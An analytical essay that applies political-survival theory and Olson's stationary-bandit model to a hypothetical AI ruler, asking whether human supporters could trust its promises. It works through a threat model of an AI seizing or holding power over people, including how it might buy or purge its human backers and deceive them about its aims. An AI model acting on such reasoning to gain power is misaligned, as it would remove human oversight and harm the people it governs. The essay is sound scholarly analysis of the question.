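# Could an AI ruler make believable promises? Commitment, succession and time horizon

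## What rulers promise their supporters and why the promises are doubted

Rulers stay in power by promising things to the people who keep them there. Generals, ministers and police chiefs do a ruler's work now, some of it dangerous, and expect money, office or protection later. Political scientists study when supporters believe such promises and what happens when they stop believing them. An AI system that governed people, or was trying to, might also depend on human help and would then have to offer something in return. But an AI has no natural life span, its operators can copy it, and it is hard to tell from outside what its goals are. It is therefore unclear whether supporters would have more or less reason to believe an AI's promises than a human ruler's.

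The Philippines in the 1980s is a human example of the problem. Ferdinand Marcos, who had ruled since the 1960s, had lupus, an autoimmune disease, and his staff hid it. In *Marcos foes—and friends—wanted him to give up power* (Rimban, 2011), a former aide described three or four transplants that the palace never disclosed. Before one kidney operation, the press office photographed Marcos jogging so it could release the pictures while he was in hospital. Politicians guessed he was ill anyway, and both allies and opponents began to worry about who would succeed him. The CIA's secret assessment *The Philippines* (February 1985) described members of his inner circle competing for position. The defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, was promoting himself in the media, as was General Fabian Ver, who wanted his old post as armed forces chief back. Marcos had kept the rules of succession vague, and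 the agency thought a chaotic contest was probable. On 22 February 1986, Enrile and the deputy chief of staff, Fidel Ramos, seized the military headquarters in Manila and called on the army to join them. Marcos lost power that month and died in exile three years later.

In an essay for the Hoover Institution, the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith write that Marcos's loyalists began to leave as his lupus advanced, because backers stay only while they expect a leader to keep delivering power and money. The mutineers gave other reasons. According to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Leaders Renounce Marcos, Seize Bases* (1986), they said that Marcos had won the election of 7 February by fraud, and Enrile added that he had acted on reports that Marcos was about to arrest him. The Christian Science Monitor's *Marcos's fall* gives more credit to reformist officers, who had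 their own plot, than to either leader of the mutiny. Illness was probably one cause among several. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tell a similar story about the Shah of Iran, who had cancer in 1979 when much of his army stood aside and let a revolution succeed. That case is harder to use as evidence because nobody has established who around the Shah knew he was sick, as *The death of an emperor* (Khoshnood and Khoshnood, 2016) points out.

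### Whom a ruler has to pay, and in what

This reading of Marcos draws on selectorate theory, which Bueno de Mesquita, Smith, Siverson and Morrow set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2005, first published in 2003). The theory assumes that rulers want above all to stay in power. It defines the selectorate, of size S, as everyone with at least a nominal say in who rules, and the winning coalition, of size W, as the members of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power.

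The sizes of the two groups can vary enormously. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of England in 1199, when Richard I died and the whole selectorate was the 197 barons and the pope who chose his successor. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq every adult could vote, so S was large, but Hussein needed only the support of the Republican Guard and his own clan. In a modern democracy both groups number in the millions. The paper applies the same scheme to companies and other organisations, so the scheme does not require a state or a king.

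A ruler can reward supporters with public or private goods. Public goods, such as clean water, national defence or the rule of law, benefit everyone, including people who don't support the ruler. Private goods, such as cash, government contracts or a licence to take bribes, go only to members of the winning coalition. The ruler's preference depends mostly on W, the size of that coalition. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 coins to spend each year, and public works costing the full sum would be worth 20 coins to every resident. With a coalition of 10, the ruler could instead give each member 100 coins, which they would much prefer. With a coalition of 200, each member would get only 5 coins and would prefer the public works. With a coalition of 50, the two options would be worth the same to each member.

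Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, write the ruler's spending as M = pg + Wx, where g is the quantity of public goods, p is their unit price, W is the number of coalition members, and x is the private reward each member receives. W acts as the price of private rewards, because raising every member's reward by one coin costs W coins. Unlike the ruler in the example, who buys only one kind of good, their rulers buy some of both, but spending still shifts from private to public goods as the coalition grows.

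The kind of payment also affects how much a supporter can lose. A member of the coalition of 10 who falls out of favour loses all 100 coins, while a member of the coalition of 200 still has the clean water. Supporters paid in private goods therefore care a great deal about whether the ruler will keep them on, especially where S is large and substitutes are easy to find. Almost any Soviet citizen had a tiny chance of rising to political prominence, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues note that this let the ruling elite readily replace anyone disloyal.

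Their best-known illustration is Leopold II, who was king of Belgium from 1865 and also personally owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. In Belgium he depended on an elected government, and he backed public works, the right to strike and laws protecting women and children. In the Congo he depended on a small armed force, which he let grow rich on slave labour while as many as 10 million people may have died. They conclude from this contrast that institutions, not Leopold's character, explain the difference. A single case cannot prove that, because a European king of that period may have cared about Belgians and not about Africans. But the example does show how the theory predicts rulers' behaviour from whose support they need. It would treat an AI ruler the same way, whatever its designers had hoped it would value.

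Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, dispute the 2003 book's claim that coalition size accounts for most of what people credit to democracy. They argue that its statistics omit important variables, which biases the results. A question about promises doesn't depend on that claim. It requires only the more modest idea that supporters weigh what a ruler will give them against what they could get elsewhere. A more relevant objection is that members of a small coalition often have power of their own, from rank, wealth or competence, and do not lose everything when the ruler goes. Enrile, who had presidential ambitions and rich friends, was better placed to break with the ruler than General Ver, whom the CIA described as lacking a strong independent base.

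### Support first, payment later

Much of what a ruler offers lies in the future, so supporters have reason to doubt it. Suppose a president promises a colonel a ministry in September if he clears a square of protesters in March. By September, the president must give up a valuable post for help he already has, and he may prefer to give it to someone else. No judge in the country will force him to keep his promise. The colonel can foresee all this in March, while he is deciding whether to send in his men.

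A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe the ruler will keep when it comes due. Even a sincere promise may not be credible. The president may fully intend in March to hand over the ministry in September, and the colonel may know it, but the colonel still has to judge whether the president will be able to do so in September and will still want to.

Rivals also have trouble making believable promises, which helps the incumbent. In a talk in the Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita explains that a challenger can offer defectors a huge lump sum today, up to the contents of the palace, but cannot commit to keeping them in the coalition tomorrow. A new ruler wants to find out who is personally attached to him and drop the rest. So a supporter considering changing sides compares two doubtful promises. To keep its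 supporters, an AI ruler would likewise only have to be more believable than its rivals.

Supporters can doubt that a ruler will be able to keep its promises, or that it will be willing to. People who argue about AI rulers often answer one of these doubts as if it were the other.

Death is the most obvious reason a ruler may be unable to keep promises. A leader cannot hand out rewards "from beyond the grave", as Bueno de Mesquita and Smith put it, and the successor will have favourites of his own. A ruler who loses office or runs out of money cannot deliver the rewards either. In Egypt in 2011, President Hosni Mubarak was very old and rumoured to be seriously ill, and it was unclear whether he could keep securing American aid. According to the Hoover Institution essay, the army began looking for a better deal among his likely successors.

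If the president is healthy, rich and secure, the colonel has to fear that the president will be unwilling to pay him. Some evidence suggests that rulers do pay less once they can safely do so. Melnick, of New York University, reports that people are right to expect a lot from new leaders, and that leaders deliver less as they become established. These leaders may not be breaking their word. Bueno de Mesquita's explanation, in the Harvard Growth Lab talk, is that supporters who have survived several reshuffles feel safer about the future and so accept less in the present. Either way, rulers pay according to what they need, and gratitude has little effect. Enrile faced something worse than lower pay. He had backed Marcos for two decades and, by his own account, acted against him after hearing that he was about to be arrested. If that is true, Marcos's coalition broke up partly because of what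 he was still willing to do to his friends, and not only because of how long he had to live.

A promise's average value is the amount promised, multiplied by the chance that the ruler will still be in a position to pay and by the chance that a ruler in that position will choose to. If those chances are 90 and 50 per cent, then for one of the ten supporters in the earlier example, who has been promised 100 coins next year, the promise is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 100, or 45 coins. If the ruler were immortal and impossible to overthrow, the first chance would rise to 100 per cent, but with the second unchanged the promise would be worth only 50 coins. A rival who offered 60 coins today would still win the supporter. In practice the second chance might change too. A ruler whom nobody can remove may have less reason to pay, or more if it expects to need the same people for a long time.

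### Three things that "time horizon" can mean

Writers on rulers use "time horizon" to mean at least three different things. One is life span, the number of years before the ruler dies. Another is expected time in power. A president of 45 in a final term may live another four decades but govern for only two more years. Marcos, after the constitutional changes of 1981, could stand for any number of six-year terms, but his health would not last that long. The third is patience, or how much the ruler cares about later gains compared with present ones, and a ruler who is young and secure in office can still be very impatient. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, β. A ruler whose β is 0.9 a year treats 100 coins next year as worth 90 today, and a ruler whose β is 0.5 treats them as worth 50.

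The distinction matters for AI because the absence of natural death lengthens only its life span. An AI that never grows old can still lose power next month if a rival system displaces it or its operators switch it off. A long life also doesn't make an AI patient, because how much it cares about the distant future depends on the goals it acquired in training. An AI built to finish a task by Friday might not care about anything that happens afterward.

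A ruler's longevity does not lengthen supporters' own time horizons. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith give supporters a separate weight, ω, on long-run rewards relative to immediate ones. A 70-year-old general with a low ω gets little from the promise of a fifty-year pension, however certain, unless he cares about his children or the ruler agrees to pay them.

### When the ruler is an AI

From here on, "AI ruler" means an AI system that governs people, or is trying to, and still needs some of them to cooperate. It might need engineers to keep power stations and chip factories running, officers to obey its orders, or officials to sign documents that it cannot sign itself. These people would be its winning coalition. If it needed only a few hundred of them, then according to selectorate theory it would reward them with private goods. Many of those goods would come later, so the supporters would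 be in the colonel's position.

This whole argument assumes that an AI ruler needs people's cooperation. If it needs no one, it gains nothing from making promises and has no reason of this kind to make or keep them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* is mainly about people who might use AI to seize power, but it also raises the possibility that AI systems could replace even a coup's loyal supporters, which could apply to an AI ruler's supporters too. An AI might also need people for some years and then stop needing them, perhaps because of what they had helped it build. Its supporters would then face an extreme form of the colonel's problem, because the work they did before being rewarded would remove the AI's need to reward them.

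An AI differs from a human ruler in several ways, and people disagree about whether each makes its promises more or less believable. It does not die naturally, which removes the most common reason rulers become unable to keep their promises. Its operators, or the system itself, can copy it, so its rule could survive the loss of one machine, but it is unclear whether a copy would honour the original's promises. Outsiders might be able to inspect its workings, which they cannot do with a dictator's mind. But AI systems are also opaque, meaning that it is difficult to tell from outside what they aim at or will do. Their aims can also change within one run or from one version to the next, which is called value drift, so an AI could make a promise in good faith and later not want to keep it.

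Five views have developed from these features. The first is that an AI ruler would keep its supporters' loyalty better than any human, because supporters desert a dying ruler and an AI would not die. The theory's formal condition for a ruler's survival and data on leaders' illnesses both support this view. The second is that a ruler who cares about the far future will keep its bargains out of self-interest, since decades of cooperation are worth more than whatever it could save by cheating. The third, more technical, is that an AI could prove its intentions by opening itself to inspection or by binding itself in ways that no human can. The fourth is the sceptics' reply that people could never verify what a powerful AI wants, and that an AI planning to betray them would offer the same assurances as an honest one. The fifth, which draws on the economist Roger Myerson's model of rulers and their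 supporters, is that people can trust only a ruler they are able to remove, so the security that makes an AI ruler look dependable would be the best reason to doubt its word.

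## The view that a ruler who cannot die keeps supporters loyal

If supporters desert a dying ruler, as some of Marcos's may have done, they should have less reason to desert one that does not die. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, list ageing and death among the things that made past regimes unstable. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, a version of the same report, argues that institutions built on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, could pursue fixed goals for at least millions of years. That argument is about whether a regime's goals would last, not whether the people it depends on would stay loyal. The most useful work on loyalty is by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, who modelled how a ruler's health affects supporters and tested the model on the illnesses of real leaders.

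### What a supporter compares

In the 2018 version of the model, a supporter adds up what the ruler would provide now and in the long run, and does the same for a rival. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith start with the rival, who can offer to spend everything the government has, R, on his coalition today. Call the value of that to one supporter V(R). Once in power, the rival will settle down to spending a smaller amount, M*. The supporter then gets V(M*) if he is still in the coalition, and only the public goods, worth U(M*), if he is not. If γC is the chance that the rival keeps him, and ω is the weight he puts on the long run, then backing the rival is worth:

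V(R) + ω[γC·V(M*) + (1 − γC)·U(M*)]

The sitting ruler spends M today and has a different chance, γI, of keeping the supporter. The model also includes a term ε for everything else that affects how supporters see the ruler at that moment. A recession or a lost war makes ε negative. Staying loyal is worth:

V(M) + ε + ω[γI·V(M*) + (1 − γI)·U(M*)]

The ruler survives if the second sum is at least as large as the first, which simplifies to:

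V(M) + ε ≥ V(R) − ω(γI − γC)(V(M*) − U(M*))

Everything after the minus sign on the right is the incumbency advantage, the extra loyalty a sitting ruler has because supporters expect the ruler to keep them but fear that a rival would drop them. The larger this advantage is, the less the ruler has to spend today and the more bad news the ruler can survive.

The size of the advantage depends on the two chances. The model assumes that a new ruler picks a coalition of W people afresh from a selectorate of S, so γC is W/S. An established ruler has already got rid of the people he distrusts, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith set his γI at 1 "for convenience". They then bring in health. Let h be the chance that the ruler lives to the next period. If the ruler lives, the supporter keeps his place. If the ruler dies, a successor reshuffles the coalition and the supporter has the same W/S chance as anyone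 else. So γI = h + (1 − h)W/S. Subtracting W/S from this leaves h(1 − W/S), and the incumbency advantage becomes:

ω · h · (1 − W/S) · (V(M*) − U(M*))

When h is zero the advantage disappears, because the supporter will face a reshuffle whichever side he takes.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the ruler with 1,000 coins and a coalition of 10 spends all the money on private rewards, so people outside the coalition get nothing. A rival can offer each supporter 100 coins today. In the long run, whoever rules will pay each coalition member 50 coins, and supporters care about those coins as much as today's (ω = 1). The table gives the least the ruler must pay each supporter today to match the rival.

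| Chance that the ruler lives (h) | Incumbency advantage if S = 1,000 | Least pay today if S = 1,000 | Least pay today if S = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 75 |
| 0.98 | 48.5 | 51.5 | 75.5 |
| 0.5 | 24.75 | 75.25 | 87.5 |
| 0.1 | 4.95 | 95.05 | 97.5 |

With a selectorate of 1,000, a healthy ruler (h = 0.98) who pays 60 coins can survive a disappointment worth 8.5 coins to each supporter. If he falls ill and h drops to 0.5, 60 coins is about 15 too few to keep his supporters, and they leave even without bad news. With a selectorate of 20, health matters less because a supporter has an even chance of a place under any ruler.

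### How much not dying is worth

The advantage is proportional to h, so a ruler with a 98 per cent chance of living to the next period has 98 per cent of the advantage of a ruler that cannot die. A man in his sixties in a rich country has roughly a 2 per cent risk of dying within a year. In the example, an AI would gain about one coin per supporter from not dying compared with such a man, and far more compared with someone as ill as Marcos.

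This may understate the AI's advantage, because the model treats the long run as a single payment, while a yearly risk of death adds up. A ruler with h = 0.98 has only a 55 per cent chance of being alive in 30 years. Suppose instead that the supporter gets one coin every year, starting now, until the ruler dies, and discounts each year's delay by β. Next year's coin is then worth βh today, the following year's (βh)², and the whole stream 1/(1 − βh). Bueno de Mesquita and Smith do not make this calculation, but it uses their h. With β = 0.9, the stream is worth 10 coins if the ruler cannot die, 8.5 if h is 0.98 and 1.8 if h is 0.5. Making a healthy ruler immortal would therefore raise the value of the promise by 18 per cent, while restoring a very sick ruler to health would multiply it nearly five times.

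The result depends heavily on how patient the supporters are. For a supporter with β = 0.99, the stream is worth 34 coins under the healthy human and 100 under the deathless ruler. Few people are that patient about their own pay. If such a supporter also has a 2 per cent chance of dying each year and does not care about his heirs, the deathless ruler's promise is worth only 34 coins to him. The view is therefore most convincing for supporters that can outlast a person, such as a company, a church or a family that plans for later generations.

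The h in the model covers only natural death, but an AI that cannot die can still lose power in other ways. If the chance of that is 10 per cent a year, its h is effectively 0.9, and its stream is worth 5.3 coins at β = 0.9, well below the ageing human's 8.5. Publishing a date for retiring the system would affect its supporters much as a human ruler's terminal diagnosis affects theirs.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2017), in *Political Succession*, also find that a higher risk of losing power in one way raises the risk of losing it in others. They add coups and mass uprisings to selectorate theory, along with shocks to the leader's health, the economy and government revenue. A soldier who expects a coup next month has less reason to fire on protesters today, so the protesters have a better chance. An AI would avoid shocks from ill health, but a cut in its revenue or a credible threat to shut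 it down could start the same process.

### Whether supporters leave sick rulers

To test the model, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith needed to know which leaders had been seriously ill in office and whether the people around them could tell. Leaders hide illness, so the researchers inferred it from how leaders later died. They extended a standard dataset of national leaders to the end of 2016 and coded the obituaries of those who died within ten years of leaving office, partly by machine and partly by hand. Of 1,048 such leaders, they judged that 446 had died of chronic illnesses such as cancer, which close advisers would have found hard to miss. They attributed 122 deaths to acute illnesses, such as infections, that nobody could have foreseen. Another 198 cases were unclear because the obituaries gave only "heart attack" or "natural causes".

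The main analysis covers 1,473 leaders, with 7,955 observations and 1,220 removals from office by domestic opponents or by ordinary political means. Deaths in office do not count as removals. The analysis uses a Weibull hazard model, which estimates a leader's risk of losing office at a given moment, if still in power, and allows that risk to rise or fall with time in office. In the year a leader died of a chronic illness, the risk of removal was nearly four times that of a healthy leader. For leaders who died of other natural causes, it was about 2.5 times that of a healthy leader. The same estimates imply that the risk was already about double one year before a death from chronic illness.

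Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that economic growth was about two percentage points higher in the year a leader died of chronic illness than at other times in the same country. This counts against another explanation for why supporters left these leaders, that sick people govern badly, because growth should then have fallen as death approached. They take the higher growth as a sign that ailing leaders spend more and relax their control to keep support, as the lower rows of the table would suggest. However, the result is only indirect evidence of higher pay. Sick leaders whose economies slumped may also have lost office sooner, which would leave leaders with stronger economies overrepresented in the data.

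The difference between foreseeable and unforeseeable deaths is less clear than the theory requires. If supporters leave because they see death coming, the risk of removal should not rise before a death from sudden illness, yet it was 2.5 times higher before the unforeseeable deaths too. This must be partly because that group includes many of the unclear heart attacks, some of which will have followed years of visible decline. Losing power might also shorten a leader's life, in which case some of these leaders were close to death because they had lost power. The study cannot rule this out, since it infers health from when and how people died and has no record of what anyone knew at the time.

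Share prices in Indonesia give better evidence of what people believed while a ruler was still alive. Rumours about President Suharto's health spread several times in the last years of his rule. Fisman examined six of these episodes, from 1995 to 1997, in *Estimating the Value of Political Connections*, using up to 79 firms. In every episode, the shares of firms with closer ties to Suharto did worse than those of other firms, although the difference was statistically weak in some. In early July 1996, each extra point on Fisman's index of connections was associated with a return almost one percentage point lower. Investors evidently expected a tie to Suharto to be worth less under another ruler, as the theory assumes supporters do. But supporters may be slower to act on that belief, because an investor can sell shares in minutes at little risk, while a general who changes sides may be shot.

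The evidence is weaker for coups and uprisings, which matter most to rulers with small coalitions. In the smallest-coalition systems, 46 per cent of leaders lost power through coups, revolts or other irregular means and 24 per cent through regular ones. The estimated effect of chronic illness on irregular removal was about as large as its effect on regular removal, but it was less precise and not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The researchers note that they counted as healthy any leader who was killed, which would hide some of the effect.

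The theory also implies that illness should be most dangerous to leaders with small coalitions, because their supporters lose most in a reshuffle. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith stress this in the abstract of their 2018 paper, but the difference between small and large coalitions was not statistically significant in their main analysis or in the further checks in their appendix. In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (2022), they estimated that chronic illness raised the yearly risk of a coup attempt by about six percentage points in the middle of their scale of coalition size, but did not raise it at all in the smallest coalitions. One possible reason is that leaders who see a threat coming prevent the coup by purging their supporters or making concessions. An AI ruler that depended on a few hundred people would be at the small end of that scale, where the evidence that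 supporters desert a dying ruler is weakest.

Some rulers seem to lose their supporters when their health fails, but many keep them until they die. Robert Mugabe kept the loyalty of Zimbabwe's army and elite for most of his 37 years in power, even through an economic collapse. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith attribute his fall to failing health and fear that his wife would succeed him. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016), by the political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor, covers all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still intact a year later in 87 per cent of cases, and a coup took place in the year of the death in only 6 per cent. Rumours that Uzbekistan's president, Islam Karimov, was gravely ill circulated for weeks before he died in 2016, and power then passed smoothly to his prime minister.

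These figures cannot show how often supporters desert a sick autocrat, because they leave out most of the autocrats who were deserted. They do cast doubt on the assumption that every place in the coalition becomes open again when a ruler dies. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor argue that the elite usually unites behind a successor because infighting would endanger everyone's privileges. Suppose that supporters in the example expect a successor to keep them with a probability of 80 per cent instead of 1 per cent. A ruler with a 50 per cent chance of surviving then has an advantage of 44.5 coins instead of 24.75, compared with 49.5 for a ruler who cannot die. A human regime with a dependable succession could therefore get most of the advantage that an AI would gain from not dying.

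### Secure loyalty makes supporters cheaper

The benefit of a ruler's long life goes mainly to the ruler. In the table, a supporter gets at least 75 coins from a ruler who may well die and as little as 50.5 from one who cannot. Bueno de Mesquita explains in the Harvard Growth Lab talk that a leader has to pay the coalition just enough that its members would not gain by defecting. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) had already argued in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* that fear of exclusion creates a norm of loyalty, which lets leaders stay in power with less effort.

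In a later paper, *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita model how this develops over a ruler's time in office. They drop the assumption that a new leader reshuffles the coalition all at once. Their leader likes or trusts some supporters more than others but takes time to find out which. Supporters flatter the leader, who keeps assuring each of them that they are safe until the moment of dismissal. In each period the leader has some chance of spotting each disliked supporter, and replaces those it spots. Suppose half of the original coalition is disliked and the chance of spotting each disliked supporter is 20 per cent a year. An average supporter then has a 10 per cent chance of losing his place in the first year, 5 per cent after five years and 2 per cent after ten. Fidel Castro replaced two of his 21 original ministers by the end of 1959 and four more in 1960.

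In the model, supporters accept smaller rewards as the danger of dismissal falls, but leaders do not cut rewards by the full amount they could. A long-serving leader therefore spends less and is also harder to overthrow. Melnick and his co-authors tested the predictions about rewards on 165 countries between 1970 and 2019, using an index of public goods, private goods and freedom of assembly to measure total rewards. The index fell by about 13 per cent of a standard deviation between a leader's first and tenth years, while a change from a fairly small coalition to a fairly large one raised it by about one standard deviation. Tenure therefore has a small effect in these data. The evidence is weaker when comparing different years of the same leader's rule, where only the results for freedom of assembly and torture remained significant.

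A human leader's departure interrupts this decline because the next leader has to be generous again. Melnick and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason why countries adopt term limits. Supporters of an AI that stayed in power for a century might never see that return to generosity. Their places would be secure, but their pay would stay near the minimum. An AI that monitored people closely could also remove unwanted supporters much faster than a human could. If it had an 80 per cent chance a year of identifying each unwanted supporter, the average risk of dismissal in the example would be 40 per cent in the first year and 3 per cent in the third. Joining would therefore be riskier than under a human leader, but supporters who survived the first few years would be safer.

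### An AI that is still seeking power

All of this concerns an established ruler. An AI trying to take power from a human government would be the challenger, and its backers would have to worry about whether it would keep them on after it won. In the model, each backer's chance of keeping their place would be W/S, which is 1 per cent in the example with a selectorate of 1,000.

Long life does not improve those odds, because if the challenger wins, a given backer keeps his place with probability W/S whether the challenger survives to the next period or is destroyed and replaced. Life expectancy matters a little over many years, since the few backers who survived the first reshuffle would draw pay for longer. But a 1 per cent chance of a stream worth 10 coins is worth 0.1 coins today, compared with 0.085 if the challenger had the healthy human's h of 0.98. An AI could not remove the human incumbent's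 48.5-coin advantage merely by being immortal, though he would lose it by falling ill.

Winning would not remove the problem at once, because a new ruler's supporters do not yet know who will stay, which weakens the ruler's hold on them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that leaders with the smallest coalitions are the most likely to lose office in their first year and among the most likely to still be in office after ten. Their estimates imply that such a leader's risk of removal after ten years is about a third of what it was after one. Some of this drop probably reflects the early removal of weak leaders, so it does not prove that any one ruler becomes that much safer. An AI would still have to get through the early period, when its supporters would have the most reason to doubt it.

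W/S may be a poor guide to how an AI would treat its backers. In the model, a ruler chooses from a large pool of interchangeable people. If the AI needed ten chip engineers and only twelve people could do the work, it would have to keep most of them, and their chance of a place would be closer to 83 per cent than to 1 per cent. That protection would last only as long as the AI needed their skills. An AI might also lack the personal likes and dislikes that drive the purges in *Political Life Cycles*, and so have less reason to replace people who had served it well. But its backers could not count on this without knowing what it wanted from them, and they might not be able to find out.

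The incumbent would lose his advantage if a challenger could bind itself to keep its backers, which a human rival cannot credibly promise to do. Suppose that an AI could make this promise binding and was certain to survive, so that γC rose from W/S to 1. The human incumbent's γI is slightly below 1 because he may die, so his advantage of 48.5 coins would become a disadvantage of about one coin. He would have to offer each supporter 101 coins when he has only 100 to give. Almost all of this change comes from the binding promise, since a human challenger who could make it, with the same 2 per cent risk of death as the incumbent, would draw level with him.

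An AI already in power would face the same risk. Its supporters would stay loyal partly because they feared what a rival would do with them, and a rival that could guarantee their positions would remove that fear.

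## The view that a patient ruler keeps bargains out of self-interest

A ruler may break a promise even if it is certain to be around when the promise comes due. According to the second view, a ruler with a long future would usually keep its promises, because people it cheated today would stop cooperating with it for years. Economists first used this argument to explain why dictators leave their subjects anything at all, and one of them has recently applied it to a superintelligent AI.

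### Why a bandit might settle down

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson set out to explain a puzzle from 1920s China, when warlords controlled much of the country. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed the people in his territory heavily, yet most of them apparently preferred him to the roving bandits he fought. Olson argued that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, since the next bandit would take it, and people who expect such raids produce little worth stealing. A bandit who stays and keeps other thieves out can take part of every harvest, because his victims keep the rest and so go on planting. Both he and his victims end up better off than if he roved.

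A stationary bandit also gains by spending some of his takings on his victims. If he collects a third of any rise in the country's income, a road is worth building as long as each coin he spends on it raises that income by at least three coins. Olson calls this stake in the country's output an encompassing interest. It has limits, because self-interest also leads the ruler to raise taxes until any further increase would reduce his revenue. Olson left the formal proofs to a later article with Martin McGuire, *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996).

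How the ruler treats property depends on how long he expects to rule. Suppose a mill is worth 100 coins and pays 10 coins a year in tax. A ruler who expects 20 more years in power will collect 200 coins from it, so he does better to leave it with its owner. A ruler who expects to be gone in three years will collect only 30, so he gains by seizing the mill. He also gains by refusing to repay his debts and by printing money, since someone else will face the consequences. A ruler with no future behaves like a roving bandit. Olson thought this gave subjects a selfish reason to mean it when they said "long live the king", and to welcome an heir whose inheritance the king would want to protect.

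Olson thought that an autocrat's promises are never completely credible. No court can enforce them, and a ruler with a long time horizon may come to have a short one if he loses his heir or his hold on the army. For the same reasons, Olson thought his own model was too optimistic about how well autocracies perform.

### Property under long-serving autocrats

Clague, Keefer and colleagues (1996), including Olson, tested the argument in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies*. Nobody can observe how long a ruler expects to last, so they used how long he had already lasted. Records of coups from 1948 to 1982 partly justified this choice, since the chance of a coup attempt was 32 per cent in an autocrat's first year, 20 per cent in his second and below 10 per cent in most years after his sixth. They measured the security of property in six ways, including ratings that firms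 sell to foreign investors, bankers' estimates of the risk that a government will default, and the share of a country's money that people keep in banks, since people who fear for their deposits hold cash instead.

Comparisons between different autocrats linked longer tenure to more secure property on all six measures, although only three results were statistically significant. Comparisons between periods within the same country gave five significant results out of six. The effects were modest. As an autocrat's tenure rose from two years to ten, the share of money in banks rose by about two percentage points, and one of the investor ratings rose by 0.9 points on a 16-point scale.

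Some of the details fit Olson's explanation. Within countries, the tenure of elected leaders made little difference, as one would expect if courts protect property in a democracy and the leader's own interest protects it in an autocracy. Among autocrats, the effect came mainly from those with no effective legislature to restrain them. But rulers who respect property may last longer because they respect it. Clague and colleagues tried, without much success, to rule this out by using the ruler's age on taking power and his predecessor's time in office to isolate the effect of tenure. Only one measure then gave a significant result in the expected direction, and another gave a significant result in the opposite direction.

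Later work has not settled the matter. *Property rights in dictatorships* compares monarchies with military, one-party and multiparty autocracies and finds that monarchies protect property relatively well. It attributes this to dynastic succession, which lets rulers and their circle expect to matter after the king's death. But Besley and Ghatak (2010) found that regimes with longer tenure tend to have less secure property rights. Clague and colleagues had already described one way this could happen. An insecure autocrat can seize assets to pay his soldiers and allies, and if this keeps him in power, some of the worst expropriators will be among the longest-serving rulers.

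Clague and colleagues also argue that natural death shortens an autocrat's horizon less than people might think. Even an 80-year-old American man could expect to live more than another five years, and a coup was usually the greater danger. If they are right, an AI ruler's inability to die would add little to its restraint, and being hard to overthrow would add much more.

### A superintelligent tax collector

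Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks how an AI would behave if it cared nothing for people but wanted something they produce. His example is an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and needs zinc, which people own. If governments can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI buys its zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish but people can move to a rival AI's territory, a patient AI takes only some of the zinc, because people who lost everything would leave. In the harsher case most like an AI ruler's, nobody can punish the AI or escape it.

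Here the AI can trade, tax or steal. Trading brings it E in every period. Taxing brings it T in every period. Stealing everything brings it S once and a smaller amount, s, in every later period, because people who have lost everything have less reason to produce. Thompson assumes that S is greater than T, T is greater than s, and s is greater than E. Trading therefore never wins, and the AI has to choose between taxing for ever, which is worth T/(1 − β), and stealing, which is worth S + βs/(1 − β). Taxing is at least as good when:

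β(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose S is 100 coins, T is 30 and s is 5. If the AI taxes, it gives up 70 coins today and gains 25 in every later year. It will tax if β is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. Since β = 1/(1 + r), that corresponds to a discount rate r of about 36 per cent a year, so the AI would not have to be very patient. The table shows what each choice is worth in coins. The last column changes only s, raising it to 40.

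| Discount factor (β) | Taxing for ever | Stealing everything, s = 5 | Stealing everything, s = 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 60 | 105 | 140 |
| 0.74 | 115 | 114 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 145 | 460 |
| 0.99 | 3,000 | 595 | 4,060 |

Thompson expects a real superintelligence to pass this test easily. Its operators, or the AI itself, can back it up, so it has no natural life span, and nearly all of its existence lies in the future. He infers that it would value later gains far more than a human does. This inference needs evidence about what AI systems want and how long they would stay in power.

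The required patience also depends on how much there is to steal. In the example, the first haul is only a little more than three years' tax. If people owned wealth worth 600 coins, built up over generations, β would have to be at least 0.96 for the AI to prefer taxing them to seizing their wealth.

Both Olson and Thompson assume a ruler who wants revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Stalin and Mao were stationary bandits but did not behave like profit-maximisers. Both ruled for decades, and their governments' policies contributed to famines that killed millions of the people they taxed. Thompson's answer is that almost any goal requires resources, so even an AI with a very strange goal would avoid wasting them. This is persuasive if the goal is to make paperclips, but less so if it concerns people themselves, such as what they believe or how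 they live, because the AI might then accept a large loss of output to get its way.

### When the ruler does better without its subjects

The result depends heavily on the assumption that T exceeds s, as the last column of the table shows. If stealing everything leaves the AI with 40 coins a year, more than the 30 it would get in tax, β would have to be at least 1.17 for it to keep the bargain. No ruler who prefers income sooner rather than later has a β above 1, so no amount of patience is enough. More patience actually makes stealing more profitable, raising the AI's gain from 80 coins at a β of 0.5 to 1,060 coins at a β of 0.99.

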